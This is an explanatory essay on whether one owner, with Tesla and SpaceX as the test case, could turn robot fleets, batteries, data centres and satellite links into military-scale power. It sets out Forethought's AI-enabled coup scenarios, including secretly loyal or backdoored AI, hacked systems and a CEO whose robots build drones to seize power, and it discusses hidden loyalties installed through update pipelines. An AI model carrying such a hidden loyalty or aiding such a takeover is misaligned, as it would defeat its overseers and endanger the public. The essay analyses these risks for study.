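# Private robot fleets, energy and computing: could one owner gain military-scale physical power?

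## What physical power consists of and who owns its parts

A humanoid robot is a machine with legs, arms and hands, built to work in places made for people. Tesla, the American maker of electric cars and batteries, announced in October 2026 that it had begun series production of one, called Optimus, in Fremont, California, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). Elon Musk runs both Tesla and SpaceX, which launches rockets, sells satellite internet and supplies computing capacity to other firms. Robots can carry, build and guard, and they can fight if armed. A person who commanded a very large number of them, and the electricity, data centres and networks they depend on, might gain the kind of physical capacity that people normally associate with armies. Some people see a large private fleet as a potential army, some think no private owner could ever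 use one against a state, and some worry much more about governments with robots than about companies with them.

The dispute is partly about machines and factories and partly about the word "power", which people use for anything from a tank to a market share. Physical power here means the ability to move, build, guard, block or destroy things in the world, including by withholding infrastructure that others need. This definition starts from an article on AI governance, *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026), which divides power in society into five kinds. Economic power allocates resources, epistemic power controls data and what passes for fact, narrative power shapes how people interpret those facts, and authoritative power rests on people accepting a command as legitimate. The fifth kind, physical power, is the ability "to apply or constrain movement, force,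 violence, and spatial access". *The Digital Gorilla* locates it in military capabilities, law enforcement and control over critical infrastructure.

Armies and police forces mostly belong to states, but infrastructure often belongs to companies. In their map of who holds which kind of power, Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues assign the military, the police and control of infrastructure to the state, and ownership of physical infrastructure, industrial assets and logistics systems to enterprises. Ordinary people get mass mobilisation, protest and self-defence. Robotics appears in a separate column for AI, because the article treats some AI systems as actors in society alongside people, states and firms. This placement is awkward for analysing private fleets because it leaves out the owner. A robot that gets its software from a company belongs with the company's other assets, at least while the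 company controls it.

The clause about withholding infrastructure makes the definition broad. A firm that can stop the cranes in a port can close the port without touching anybody. Under this definition, every electricity supplier and haulage company already has some physical power, so people worry about how much of it one owner can gather and whether the pieces work together.

### The four parts

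The robots do the moving, guarding and blocking. They are one form of embodied AI, which is AI that senses and acts through a machine such as a robot, drone or vehicle. Humanoids get most of the attention because they could in principle take over people's work in the buildings where it is done now. Armies also use uncrewed ground vehicles, which are wheeled or tracked military robots with no one on board. On Tesla's October 2025 earnings call, the finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, recalled Musk telling colleagues about four years earlier that a Tesla is "a robot on wheels" (transcript published by AlphaStreet). Taken literally, that means almost all of Tesla's existing robots are cars. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) gives 9.7 million vehicles delivered over the company's lifetime and 1.48 million active subscriptions to its driving software, which for now requires a driver who watches the road.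 A car can block a road or carry a load, but it can't climb stairs or search a building.

Robots stop when their batteries run down, and data centres need electricity every second, so the energy supply determines how long both can keep running. Solar panels, gas turbines and the public grid supply the electricity, and storage covers any gaps. Storage is usually measured in gigawatt-hours. One gigawatt-hour would run a data centre drawing 100 megawatts for ten hours. On the call that AlphaStreet transcribed, Musk suggested that an Optimus wouldn't need to charge because it could work while plugged in. That is true of a robot at a factory bench, but a robot on patrol couldn't stay plugged in.

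Battery storage also supports computing. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) quotes a post in which Tesla presents its Megapack, a battery for grids and large sites, as a way to power big data centres, smooth out their spikes in demand and help new ones meet the rules for connecting to the grid.

Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Training happens in data centres, but running a trained model, which engineers call inference, can happen either there or on a chip inside the machine. The location affects whether a robot can be stopped from outside. If the link drops, a robot that sends its camera images to a server and waits for instructions becomes useless, but one with the model on board can carry on. Tesla runs its models on board its cars. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI software, told investors on the AlphaStreet call that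 reasoning on a server is comparatively easy, but a car has to decide in real time, so the reasoning must fit into the car's computer. Musk added that Grok, the chatbot made by his AI company xAI, would never fit, and that Tesla's models are less than a tenth its size. Tesla's Optimus robot nonetheless used Grok to recognise and produce speech, so at that point it already relied on a second Musk company.

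Musk also floated the idea of using parked cars as a data centre. He reckoned that 100 million cars, each with a kilowatt of computing, would supply 100 gigawatts, with power and cooling already in place. These figures are hypothetical. Tesla has delivered about a tenth of that number of cars, and even if all of them were still running and had a kilowatt of computing each, the total would be only about 10 gigawatts.

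Communications carry orders to the machines and data back. They also allow teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, as an operator might want to do when the software gets stuck. Most users of robots will rent their connections from a telephone or cable company. SpaceX operates its own satellite internet service, Starlink (Mathur, 2026, *Musk says Tesla-SpaceX merger being considered, special committees formed*), so it doesn't have to.

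Someone who owned all four of these might have only four separate businesses without remote updates, which send new software or instructions over a network to many machines at once. Tesla's plan for its Optimus robots shows how such updates connect the parts. The company has millions of cars sending back driving data but no comparable fleet of robots, so it intends to set up an "Optimus Academy" where 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise a wide range of tasks. According to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*, what they learn feeds into the next version of the model. The network would carry the robots' experience to data centres, which would use it to train a new model. Tesla could then load that model onto every robot it has built, without training each one separately.

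This already happens routinely with cars. Tesla reported that in July 2026 it was sending a slimmed-down release of its driving software to cars with an older computer, first in the United States and then in South Korea. Elluswamy told investors on a 2025 call that customers' cars and the company's own robotaxis run the same algorithms with a few minor differences, so one team's work changes how both behave. But on the same call Musk advised most customers to wait for the second revision of version 14 before downloading it, which implies that buyers had some say over when new software was installed.

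Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues make the general point about humanoids in a single sentence. Even robots that can do only a few things, they argue, can shift control away from the institution that uses them and towards the designers, the maintainers and the "update pipeline". A hospital that buys fifty robots has fifty robots on its books. If the manufacturer can rewrite what they do overnight, the manufacturer has them too. For this reason a fleet means all the robots that one owner can instruct or update remotely, whoever bought or houses them. (An update could also install a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve a particular person's interests against those of its official users. Nothing about the four parts makes that likely, but the update is the obvious route.)

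### What would count as military scale

Military-scale capacity is physical capacity comparable to a national army or police force in numbers, endurance and coordination. A fleet would need all three, so neither a million robots with flat batteries nor fifty highly capable ones would qualify.

Armies and police forces publish how many people they employ, but comparing a robot fleet with them requires an estimate of how much work each robot does. On the October 2025 call in the AlphaStreet transcript, Musk guessed that an Optimus would achieve about five times a person's yearly productivity because it could work around the clock. At that rate, 200,000 robots would do the yearly work of a million people. If a robot turns out to be half as productive as a person, the same work would take two million robots, ten times as many. Musk's figure is a sales forecast for a product that Tesla hadn't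 yet put into production. It is also a guess about labour, and a comparison with soldiers in combat might be quite different. Armies also employ many people who cook, drive, repair and keep accounts, and a robot fleet would still need people for some of those jobs. It is therefore more useful to count the robots working on a given day at a given task, because comparing factory output directly with an army's headcount will overstate or understate what the fleet can do.

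Endurance is better measured in days than in number of robots. The measure is how long the fleet could keep working if outsiders stopped supplying electricity, spare parts and repairs. Reliability is a weak point, and ETV Bharat describes it as a major hurdle for Optimus, which Tesla wants to run safely for long periods without frequent repairs or broken parts.

Coordination means that one order produces a joint action. Remote updates provide part of this with little extra effort, since they can give every machine the same skills at about the same time. But ten thousand robots that each stack boxes well would still need a plan to act together as a military unit. A fault in a shared model also shows up in all of them at once.

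Matching an army is also different from matching a police force, because soldiers have to defeat an armed opponent, while police officers have to be present across a territory where most people don't resist. A fleet that would lose to any army might still guard many buildings or close many roads. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe power as relational, meaning that it depends on whom an actor faces, and this applies to the scale of a fleet's power too. They also expect that in a crisis physical power consolidates and "states regain dominance". If that is right, a fleet's strength in normal times overstates the strength it would have in a crisis.

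Self-built hard power is an armed force of AI-controlled machines that a private group builds itself rather than takes over. A company with an unarmed civilian fleet doesn't have it, but most of the components of an armed force are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. A battery, for example, can power a clinic or a barracks.

### What Tesla and SpaceX hold

The two Musk companies are the natural test case because together they cover all four parts. xAI was a third until SpaceX acquired it in February 2026, along with Grok and the social media platform X, as Mathur recounts.

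Tesla has a production line for its Optimus robots, but it is not known how many it has built. Infobae reports that the company has released neither a unit count nor a price, and that Tesla's capacity table lists Fremont as in "initial ramp" and a second Optimus factory, in Texas, as under construction. The first units go to the Academy. Musk told shareholders in December that he expected a useful robot made at scale only around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026). The Optimus fleet of late 2026 is therefore a training programme. Tesla also does not make the whole robot. Teslarati reports that in September Tesla certified three outside firms, Tuopu, Joyson and Sanhua, as mass-production partners for Optimus components.

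Batteries, by contrast, are already being deployed in large volumes. Tesla deployed 31.4 gigawatt-hours of storage in 2024 and 32.5 in the first three quarters of 2025, according to pv magazine's *Tesla Energy output rises 84% to 43.5 GWh with record deployments* (2025). Tesla lists another 14.2 for the last quarter, which brings the 2025 total to 46.7. Tesla Mag's *Livraisons Tesla T3 2026* (2026) puts the first nine months of 2026 at 36.0, about 11 per cent more than in the same months of 2025. Growth has therefore slowed a lot since 2025, although Tesla says its order backlog is its largest ever.

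Most of the storage that Tesla counts as "deployed" has been sold to customers, who keep it on their land and use it themselves. A year's deployments therefore measure how much Tesla can make, and could keep if it chose to, rather than a reserve that Musk can already draw on. Estimates of factory capacity differ. In October 2025, pv magazine counted about 83 gigawatt-hours a year, assuming 40 for the Shanghai plant. Nine months later, Tesla listed 20 for Shanghai, 40 for California and a little over 6 for Nevada, about 66 in total, and warned that installed capacity isn't the same as the current rate of production. Tesla's figure is safer to use. Another plant, in Texas, has since started up.

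Tesla's supply of battery cells is a weak spot. Tesla announced in October 2026 that it had shipped its first Megapacks built entirely with its own cells. But the Nevada plant that makes cells for storage had a listed capacity of 7 gigawatt-hours a year in July and was still in the early stages of increasing production. Tesla deployed about 50 gigawatt-hours of storage in the twelve months to September. On those numbers, at least six in every seven cells must have come from other companies, which could stop selling to it. Tesla's capacity to make generating equipment is still mostly planned. MarketBeat reports that Musk aims to build enough US factory capacity to produce 100 gigawatts of solar panels a year.

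In mid-2026, Tesla had two data-centre clusters in Texas for training its models, Cortex 1 at more than 90 megawatts and Cortex 2 at more than 115. Cortex 2 serves both the cars and the humanoid robots. According to a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, the company expected to reach 400 megawatts of training compute by the end of the year. Tesla reports no communications network of its own.

SpaceX has a communications network, Starlink, and enough computing capacity to sell to others. Mathur gives third-quarter revenue of $5.25 billion for the connectivity business, which includes Starlink, and $7.56 billion for the business SpaceX calls "Super Intelligence". Its computing customers include Google and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Two of the best-known AI developers, whose models could plausibly control a robot, therefore rent some of their computing from a company that Musk controls.

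SpaceX lacks hardware on the ground and buys it from Tesla. The Business Times' *Elon Musk says SpaceX, Tesla have begun exploring merger* mentions more than $100 million worth of Cybertrucks, Tesla's pickup, and describes xAI as a major customer for Tesla's utility-scale batteries. SpaceX and Tesla are also building a chip-making venture called Terafab. Musk expects a first test chip around the middle of 2027 and volume production by the third quarter of 2028, according to Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk says SpaceX-Tesla merger is 'a good idea'* (2026). Contracts already connect these parts, but each public company has its own shareholders and directors, and either side can in principle refuse.

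### Musk's votes and the "robot army"

A single owner is a person or small group whose orders bind the companies concerned, through shares, votes or office. Whether Musk fits that description depends on the company, and he has been quite open about wanting more control of Tesla.

In October 2025 Tesla's shareholders were about to vote on a pay award for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion in stock. ISS and Glass Lewis, which advise investors on how to vote, had recommended rejecting it. On the company's earnings call Musk objected, "I just don't feel comfortable building a robot army here and then being ousted". People tend to end the quotation there, but *Elon Musk defends $1 trillion pay package* (Fore, 2025) reports that he went on to say he wanted "a strong influence" over the robot army and was not asking for current control. He thought a voting share in the mid-20s per cent would do,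 because shareholders could still fire him if he went "insane". In early 2024 he had asked on X for about 25 per cent and said that without it he would prefer to build AI and robotics products outside Tesla.

In context, the remark is a move in a negotiation over votes. He mentioned no weapons or military purpose, and he conceded that the owner of such a fleet should be removable, which counts against reading the remark as a declaration of intent. It still isn't entirely reassuring, because the full award would take his stake from 13 per cent to nearly 29 per cent, somewhat past the range he named. He also warned that he would build the robots elsewhere if he lacked enough votes, which gives shareholders a strong reason never to use the power to remove him that he says they should have.

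Tesla's shareholders approved Musk's share award. As of late 2026 he had earned none of its twelve instalments, and until he does, Tesla's corporate secretary votes those shares in the same proportions as the other shareholders vote theirs, as Mint's *Tesla sets December vote on Elon Musk’s CEO role* (2026) explains from the company's proxy filing. The filing puts his beneficial ownership at 19.8 per cent. Beneficial ownership can include shares a person has the right to acquire but hasn't yet acquired, so his share of the votes cast may be lower. The other shareholders can therefore easily outvote him in law.

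Tesla's shareholders have a real legal right to remove Musk, but in practice they don't use it. At the annual meeting on 3 December 2026 they re-elected him to the board for three years, along with the chair, Robyn Denholm, and the company's co-founder JB Straubel. In a non-binding vote, they also approved his reported 2025 pay of about $158 billion. The Business Times' *Tesla chair steers clear of SpaceX deal at annual meeting* reports that Calpers, the largest public pension fund in the United States, voted against the pay and all three directors, arguing that Denholm and Straubel were not independent enough of Musk. Norway's sovereign wealth fund opposed the pay but supported the directors. If funds of that size can vote no without visible effect, it would take some shock for shareholders to use their right to remove him.

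At SpaceX, the other shareholders cannot outvote Musk. He owns about 48 per cent of the shares, and a special class of stock with extra votes gives him more than 80 per cent of the voting power, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Tesla Merger Has Merit* (2026). The same outlet's *Tesla and SpaceX Weigh Historic Merger* (2026) says only that he has more than 50 per cent, but either figure is a majority. His votes alone therefore meet the definition of a single owner at SpaceX, while at Tesla he meets it as chief executive, for as long as the shareholders keep him in that post.

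### The merger talks

On 20 October 2026, during SpaceX's earnings call, Musk confirmed that the two companies had each set up a special committee of independent directors to consider a merger, which he thought would be "a good idea". According to the Khaleej Times, the gains he listed included joint work on AI software, chip design, robotics, connectivity and Starmind, a satellite constellation that SpaceX envisions as an orbital data centre. The list roughly covers three of the four parts of physical power, leaving out only energy.

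Musk takes no part in the committees' discussions because he has an interest on both sides. Singh, in *SpaceX, Tesla set up teams of directors to negotiate possible merger*, cites a Financial Times report that the five directors in charge are Roelof Botha and Randy Glein for SpaceX, and Denholm, Kathleen Wilson-Thompson and Jack Hartung for Tesla. Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs advise SpaceX, and Evercore advises Tesla. The proposed deal is an exchange of shares with no cash. Musk can still refuse the terms, because SpaceX has said that any deal would need his approval, as bdnews24's *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger* (2026) reports.

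At Tesla's annual meeting, Denholm told shareholders that the committees were making progress but had not reached agreement and could not guarantee that they would. Besides the price, the obstacles include SpaceX's role as a major contractor to the US military, Tesla's heavy dependence on its business in China, and the need for regulators in several countries to review the deal. The committees could also settle for something smaller, such as licences, joint ventures or supply agreements.

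The hardest vote to win is Tesla's, because approval takes half of all outstanding shares and any share that isn't voted counts as a no. If Musk's own shares count towards the total, he starts with roughly 20% of the 50% he needs. The other 30% has to come from other investors, many of whom seldom vote. Mint describes a new Tesla programme that could help. It lets small investors give a standing instruction to follow the board's recommendation at future meetings, and they can choose whether that includes votes on mergers.

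A merger of Tesla and SpaceX would affect who controls their robots and satellites, but it wouldn't add any. At the companies' October market values, about $1.5 trillion for Tesla and $2 trillion for SpaceX, the combined company would be worth about $3.5 trillion and Musk's stakes would convert into about 36 per cent of it. His share of the votes could be much higher. If SpaceX buys Tesla and his high-vote shares survive, Tesla's shareholders would become a minority in a company where his votes alone may decide everything. If the two form a new holding company with one vote per share, he would have a large block but could still be outvoted. Analysts cited by Khaleej Times expect him to control the merged company. Tesla's shareholders can dismiss him now, but the shareholders of the merged company, which would own Optimus, the battery factories and the update channel to millions of cars, probably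 couldn't. The condition that he attached to his own robot army in 2025 would then lapse.

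## The case that a private robot fleet is a potential army

People who see a large private robot fleet as a potential army mostly don't claim that any company has one now. Their worry is that a company could end up with one in the course of ordinary business, because much of what makes a robot workforce profitable would also make it useful as a force. Different writers argue for different pieces of this. Put together as strongly as possible, the argument has five premises:

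1. New software can give a general-purpose robot a new job, including guarding and fighting.
2. A modern economy will use millions of these robots.
3. One owner will be able to update a very large share of them remotely.
4. The same owner will supply the electricity, computing and communications that they run on.
5. An owner in that position no longer needs the cooperation of many people, and needing it has limited every earlier ruler and commander.

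If all five hold, the owner already has most of an army and can decide later whether to use it.

### Retraining the workforce

*Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army?* (2026) states the first two premises most boldly. It comes from RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts how new technologies displace old industries. RethinkX argues that the same machine can serve as a worker or a soldier, so a robot that stocks a warehouse could guard its perimeter, given new software and the right equipment. An army has to recruit and train people, but a robot workforce could change roles in an afternoon. Running an economy would take millions or tens of millions of robots, so RethinkX concludes that they would amount to a latent force larger than any human army in history. Since robots can build robots, that force could grow as fast as the workforce.

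RethinkX argues for the first premise but largely assumes the second, since it gives no data to support the figure of tens of millions. Its evidence that armies can convert commercial machines comes mainly from robot dogs. The US Marine Corps has tested four-legged robots with remotely operated weapons and an anti-tank rocket launcher, and China's military showed a robot dog with a rifle at a 2024 exercise in Cambodia. Several armies have modified commercial quadrupeds from makers such as the Chinese company Unitree, which says it didn't authorise the changes and doesn't support lethal use.

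These cases show that a small walking robot can carry a weapon. They offer little evidence of how quickly a fleet of warehouse robots could become a fighting force, because the robots were converted by armies, which already have weapons, ammunition and people who know how to use them. A software update could not arm warehouse robots, because someone would still have to supply the weapons. The Unitree case also weakens the idea that a maker controls its robots. If armies can rebuild a company's machines against its wishes, then whoever physically holds a robot has some control over it too.

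RethinkX partly addresses this. By "army" it means the capacity for one, and it accepts that combat would still require weapons, hardening (making the machines tough enough for a battlefield) and secure command and control. New software might give the robots the skills they need in an afternoon, but meeting those other requirements could take much longer, so it is hard to accept RethinkX's view that conversion would be quick, cheap and easy.

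The claim is also about nations. RethinkX's historical example is the car plants that switched to making tanks and aircraft in the Second World War, and those plants were filling government orders. A state already has an arsenal and a chain of command, and it can requisition what it lacks. RethinkX lists the seizure of privately owned robots among the problems that a robot army would raise. In a crisis, then, a company with a large fleet might lose it to the government rather than command it.

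### Robots that build the army

In another version of the argument, the warehouse robots make weapons in factories instead of fighting, which avoids most of the trouble of converting them for combat. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, an Oxford organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls this self-built hard power.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. Three rely on machines that the state's military has already deployed. Those machines might be designed to obey a single leader, be secretly loyal to someone else, or be hacked. The fourth is a "rapid, secret build-out of military force", the only one in which a company could supply the whole force itself.

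Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar illustrate this case with a short story. A company automates its AI research and then other mental and physical work, replaces all its employees, and invents years' worth of technology in months. It takes in trillions of dollars and builds factories full of general-purpose robots on an enormous scale. The government, worried about a monopoly, moves to break up the company. In response, the chief executive has the robots, which stay in the factories throughout, build a swarm of tiny drones. The drones neutralise the leading figures in the military and the government, and he declares himself acting head of state.

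The plan depends on speed and secrecy. Anyone who tried to build a private army today would need many people for a long time, and Forethought expects that the state would notice and shut it down long before it could challenge a national military. Advanced AI could shorten the work, since one project's AI might do more thinking about weapons research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. It could also hide the work, because a factory without staff has nobody who might talk. Speed and secrecy partly substitute for each other, since building faster leaves the state less time to discover the project.

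Davidson described a slower version in an April 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. A company expands for years into materials, construction, energy, electronics and robotics, and most people approve because the economy is growing. Eventually it has so much industrial capacity that it could switch to making weapons within a few months, and the threat of doing so might be enough. Davidson thinks this could happen without anyone planning it from the start. He finds it more plausible that a powerful person keeps trying to double their power and realises only late on that they could seize the rest. If he is right, it matters less what Musk meant when he talked about a "robot army" during a dispute over his votes.

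In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same point more briefly. They argue that a non-state actor could potentially build a new automated military from scratch, and that a company at the technological frontier might do it very quickly because of an "industrial explosion", a period of extremely fast, AI-driven industrial growth. They calculate that ten billion armed drones the size of a large beetle, at 16 cubic centimetres each, would take up about 160,000 cubic metres, less than a large aircraft hangar. They infer that someone could potentially build such a force quickly and in secret. The calculation shows that the drones would be easy to store. Making ten billion devices that each contain a battery, a radio and explosives would be a much bigger job, and their total volume is little guide to its difficulty.

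### How many drones, and how good an AI

In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin asked Davidson how small a force could stage a coup, and Davidson suggested "maybe as few as just 10,000 drones". Tesla plans to put at least that many robots in its Optimus Academy alone. If ten thousand machines of the right kind were enough, the number would soon stop being an obstacle, although humanoids in training aren't armed drones.

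Davidson bases his low figure on how military coups work, which he explains at more length in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025. He relies on the book *Seizing Power*, in which Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers don't want to fight one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. A small faction can therefore take the radio station and a few important buildings, announce that the army supports it, and succeed because each unit thinks the others have already accepted the result.

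This logic doesn't carry over well to a company. Plotters inside an army can plausibly claim that the army is with them, but a soldier who sees drones from a private factory attack the capital has much less reason to believe that his own side sent them. Davidson concedes that a third of an army can't stage a coup against the rest if the rest know that they are all loyal. A company could try to keep loyal troops from knowing this about each other by removing senior commanders first, as the chief executive does in Forethought's story, but then success would depend more on surprise than on the fleet's size.

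Whether a robot fleet could act as an army would also depend on the AI controlling it. In a Forethought paper from April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar assume AI that surpasses top human experts, using a comparable amount of computation, in weapons development, strategic planning, cyber offence and other skills that help someone seize power. They also assume it can control robots that fully replace soldiers and manual workers. They estimate that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies if AI had become as efficient as the human brain. They said such AI was far beyond the systems of the time, but noted that many researchers and industry leaders found it plausible within five or ten years. They cite an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that this could fall below $1 once factories make them in large numbers. They accept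 that matching people at every physical task would still take significant technical progress.

Forethought's argument concerns an executive whose project has a near monopoly on AI capabilities, so it does not apply to a company that has millions of useful robots but only average AI. Most of the threat comes from the AI lead, since without it the government and the company's competitors could design comparable weapons and defences. The robots matter because they can build what the AI designs.

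Davidson thinks that a tiny group probably won't seize control of the United States. He declined to give 80,000 Hours a percentage, but said that he wouldn't be confident enough to put the chance below 1 per cent. That chance covers every route, including military coups and elected leaders who dismantle the checks on their own power. He knows of no private group that has developed a new technology and then used it to take over a country. On AXRP he called corporate coups more speculative than coups by heads of state and said that companies face a much higher technical hurdle.

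He doubts corporate coups mainly because a company would struggle to hide a secret loyalty in AI that it sells to others. A company that built its own force wouldn't have to do that, so not all of his doubts apply here. But he was also unsure whether a leader without loyal machines inside the state's institutions could stage a coup with superior AI and a few automated weapons factories. He said the answer was yes if one accepts "the more sci-fi-esque claims" about superintelligence. That doubt applies to a company at least as much as to a president.

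### Whether one owner could reach every robot

An economy with millions of robots would normally have many makers and many more buyers. The argument depends on one owner being able to control a large share of the robots, which its proponents mostly assume rather than show. Tesla already sends driving software to cars that other people own, so updating a large fleet remotely is possible, at least for cars.

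There is less evidence about humanoids. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) examines the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, and describes it as conducting surveillance for its manufacturer. This doesn't show that Unitree could change every G1 at once, because a robot that sends data to its maker doesn't necessarily take orders from it. The researchers also ran an AI security program on the robot, and the program identified and prepared attacks on Unitree's own infrastructure, which is evidence that a connection between robot and maker can be dangerous for the maker. If one owner can command a whole fleet through a single channel, an intruder who gets into that channel might be able to do the same.

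Davidson suggests two ways one actor could control many robots even if their ownership appears scattered. A single company could control a network of firms and subsidiaries without this being obvious to outsiders. Or the firms could be independent but all use the same superhuman AI to design their robots, which would let whoever controls the AI put backdoors in the robots. The network of subsidiaries requires only ordinary company law, but the backdoors again depend on the near monopoly on AI.

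He also told AXRP that robots won't replace soldiers one for one. He expects an automated military to have hundreds of different AI systems controlling hundreds of kinds of equipment, and he thinks it might be really hard to ensure that all of it ultimately obeys one party. This is a problem for the argument, because a million identical robots would be easy to update but would make a rather limited army, and the more varied the equipment, the less a single update can do.

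### Fewer people who can refuse

The claim about cooperation is the best argued of the five. Forethought points out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse, and that this spreads power through society. On AXRP, Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that handed back power because too many parts of society wouldn't work with it. He thinks sufficiently capable AI might let rulers in that position replace the people who refused.

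Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, apply similar reasoning to companies. Robot owners would rely less on human workers and so have less reason to respond to their needs, while customers would come to depend on the owners for goods and services. Perlo and colleagues think this concentration of power could even help someone stage a coup. They make the argument in one paragraph of a paper mainly about civilian uses, and also say that fully autonomous military robots are not yet widely used in combat. Their argument adds a plausible economic mechanism but little evidence about coups.

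Daniel Filan, the host of the AXRP podcast, asked Davidson whether arms manufacturers, which have plenty of fighter planes, had ever used them to stage a coup. Davidson knew of no example and gave two reasons. The weapons need soldiers, who are trained by the military and strongly committed to the rule of law, and several suppliers would all have to collude. He thinks AI changes both, because autonomous weapons don't need soldiers and only one, two or three companies may end up with the most powerful AI.

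Davidson applies this argument to weapons and AI, but it also extends to electricity, computing and communications. Suppose a robot company buys its power from a utility, rents servers from a cloud provider and connects its machines through a telephone network. Each of those firms could cripple the fleet by cutting it off. If each had an even chance of refusing to support something plainly illegal, and they decided independently, the company would keep all three only one time in eight. Real suppliers would talk to each other and to the government, so the number is only an illustration. An owner of the robots, power supply, servers and network wouldn't need these suppliers' cooperation.

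Suppliers can also detect a build-out. A utility can see that a factory's consumption has tripled, and a cloud provider can see who is using most of its chips. An owner who didn't need these suppliers would find it easier to build in secret, which may help as much as removing the suppliers' ability to refuse.

A leading company could put these parts together openly. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how a firm with a temporary technological lead might secure rare earth minerals, semiconductor materials and the best sites for power generation before others recognised their importance. They list this separately from the private military, but the two would reinforce each other.

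Joint ownership removes fewer of the people who could refuse than it seems to, though. The owner's engineers and network operators replace the outside suppliers, and they can refuse too. The combined company would also still buy from suppliers further back, such as the companies that sell Tesla most of its battery cells for grid storage. A government might find a combined company easier to deal with than four separate ones, because there would be only one head office to raid.

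### What a company would need

A company with enough robots would still have to acquire weapons and a chain of command, and it would lack the legal right to use force, whereas a state already has all three.

A private robot army would need robots that could keep its supply chain running if outsiders stopped helping. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a story in which humanoid robots can do almost any human job by 2027, and by 2029 private fleets do enough mining and manufacturing to keep producing more robots. The paper presents the story as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast. Its dates look early, since Musk expects Tesla to be making useful Optimus robots at scale only around the end of 2027.

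Even in Critch and Tsimerman's story, robots don't win the war for the companies. The companies' ability to defend themselves remains "ambiguous and hotly debated", and after governments respond with military force, one company uses a biological weapon that kills most of humanity. The companies also still depend on people, though perhaps on far fewer than an army does. Employees who distrust their company leave, and those who stay become more loyal to it than to their country.

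The company would also have to arm its machines before the government stopped it. If switching the factories to weapons took six months, the plan might work against a government that needed a year to understand what was happening and act, but probably not against one that needed six weeks. Finally, the company would need a lead in AI that neither the state nor its competitors could match. Musk's companies don't have one at present, since Google and Anthropic, among others, develop AI that competes with Grok.

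A friendly government could make up for some of these gaps. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Davidson agreed with Wiblin that a president allied with the company might not enforce the laws against it having weapons, and he added that the company could keep claiming it only made general-purpose robots. But the owner would then depend on a politician who could change sides, and the argument was supposed to show that he no longer depended on such people.

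## The case that no private owner could use one against a state

Most of the arguments against the feasibility of a private robot army come from people writing about other subjects. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is about how fast AI will change the economy and leaves out military AI. Rodney Brooks, who ran a robotics group at MIT and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, writes about whether robots can do useful work. Their arguments are still relevant to a company that turned its robots on a government, because it would need robots that can do the job, in large numbers and under its own control, before anyone stopped it. Sceptics can dispute each of those conditions separately.

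### A robot worker is not a soldier

A warehouse robot has no armour, weapons or ammunition and isn't trained to fight. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) doubts that humanoids will even be much use as workers for some time. He predicts that their dexterity in real use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He says today's models grasp things painfully slowly, need a person to get them up after a fall, run for only minutes and can't recharge themselves. Whenever makers show them handling objects in front of visitors, a human operator is controlling them. The danger a walking robot poses to people nearby also rises roughly with the cube of its weight, so many makers are switching to light models that can't carry much, which makes it hard to add armour and ammunition.

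In 2026, Brooks remained skeptical of robots' abilities. In February he dismissed Musk's vision of humanoid assistants as "pure fantasy thinking" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*). By mid-year he still knew of no robot that could dependably help an old person out of bed, and of no plausible demonstration of one carrying a parcel the last ten yards from a van into a house (Brooks, 2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*). Searching a defended building is much harder than delivering a parcel to a house.

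Training the robots to fight is another obstacle. According to *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026*, the largest datasets for robot models hold about a million episodes, each a recording of one task from start to finish, while language models learn from trillions of fragments of text. Recordings of warehouse work would teach a robot little about combat. A fighting force also needs supplies. Paul Scharre, who studies autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that logistics constrain physical warfare in a way they don't constrain cyberwarfare.

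Those who worry can reply that many armed machines have neither hands nor legs. Stanford University lists ground vehicles that carry guns or grenade launchers, drone boats, and quadcopters that explode on their targets. Brooks's criticism of humanoids doesn't apply to these machines, but it does affect Forethought's scenario, because robots that assemble weapons need good hands. An owner could avoid some of that problem by using conventional industrial robots, which already do a lot of assembly. However, this would require a purpose-built production line, which is harder to disguise.

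### The sites a fleet depends on

Factories, data centres and charging stations can't move, and each stands on a state's territory. A government wouldn't have to beat the robots in a fight if it could occupy the factory, arrest the managers and disconnect the power. Short battery life also makes the robots easier to contain. A humanoid that walked at 5 kilometres an hour on a battery that lasted a full hour, which is generous by Brooks's account, could go only 2.5 kilometres from its charger before it had to turn back.

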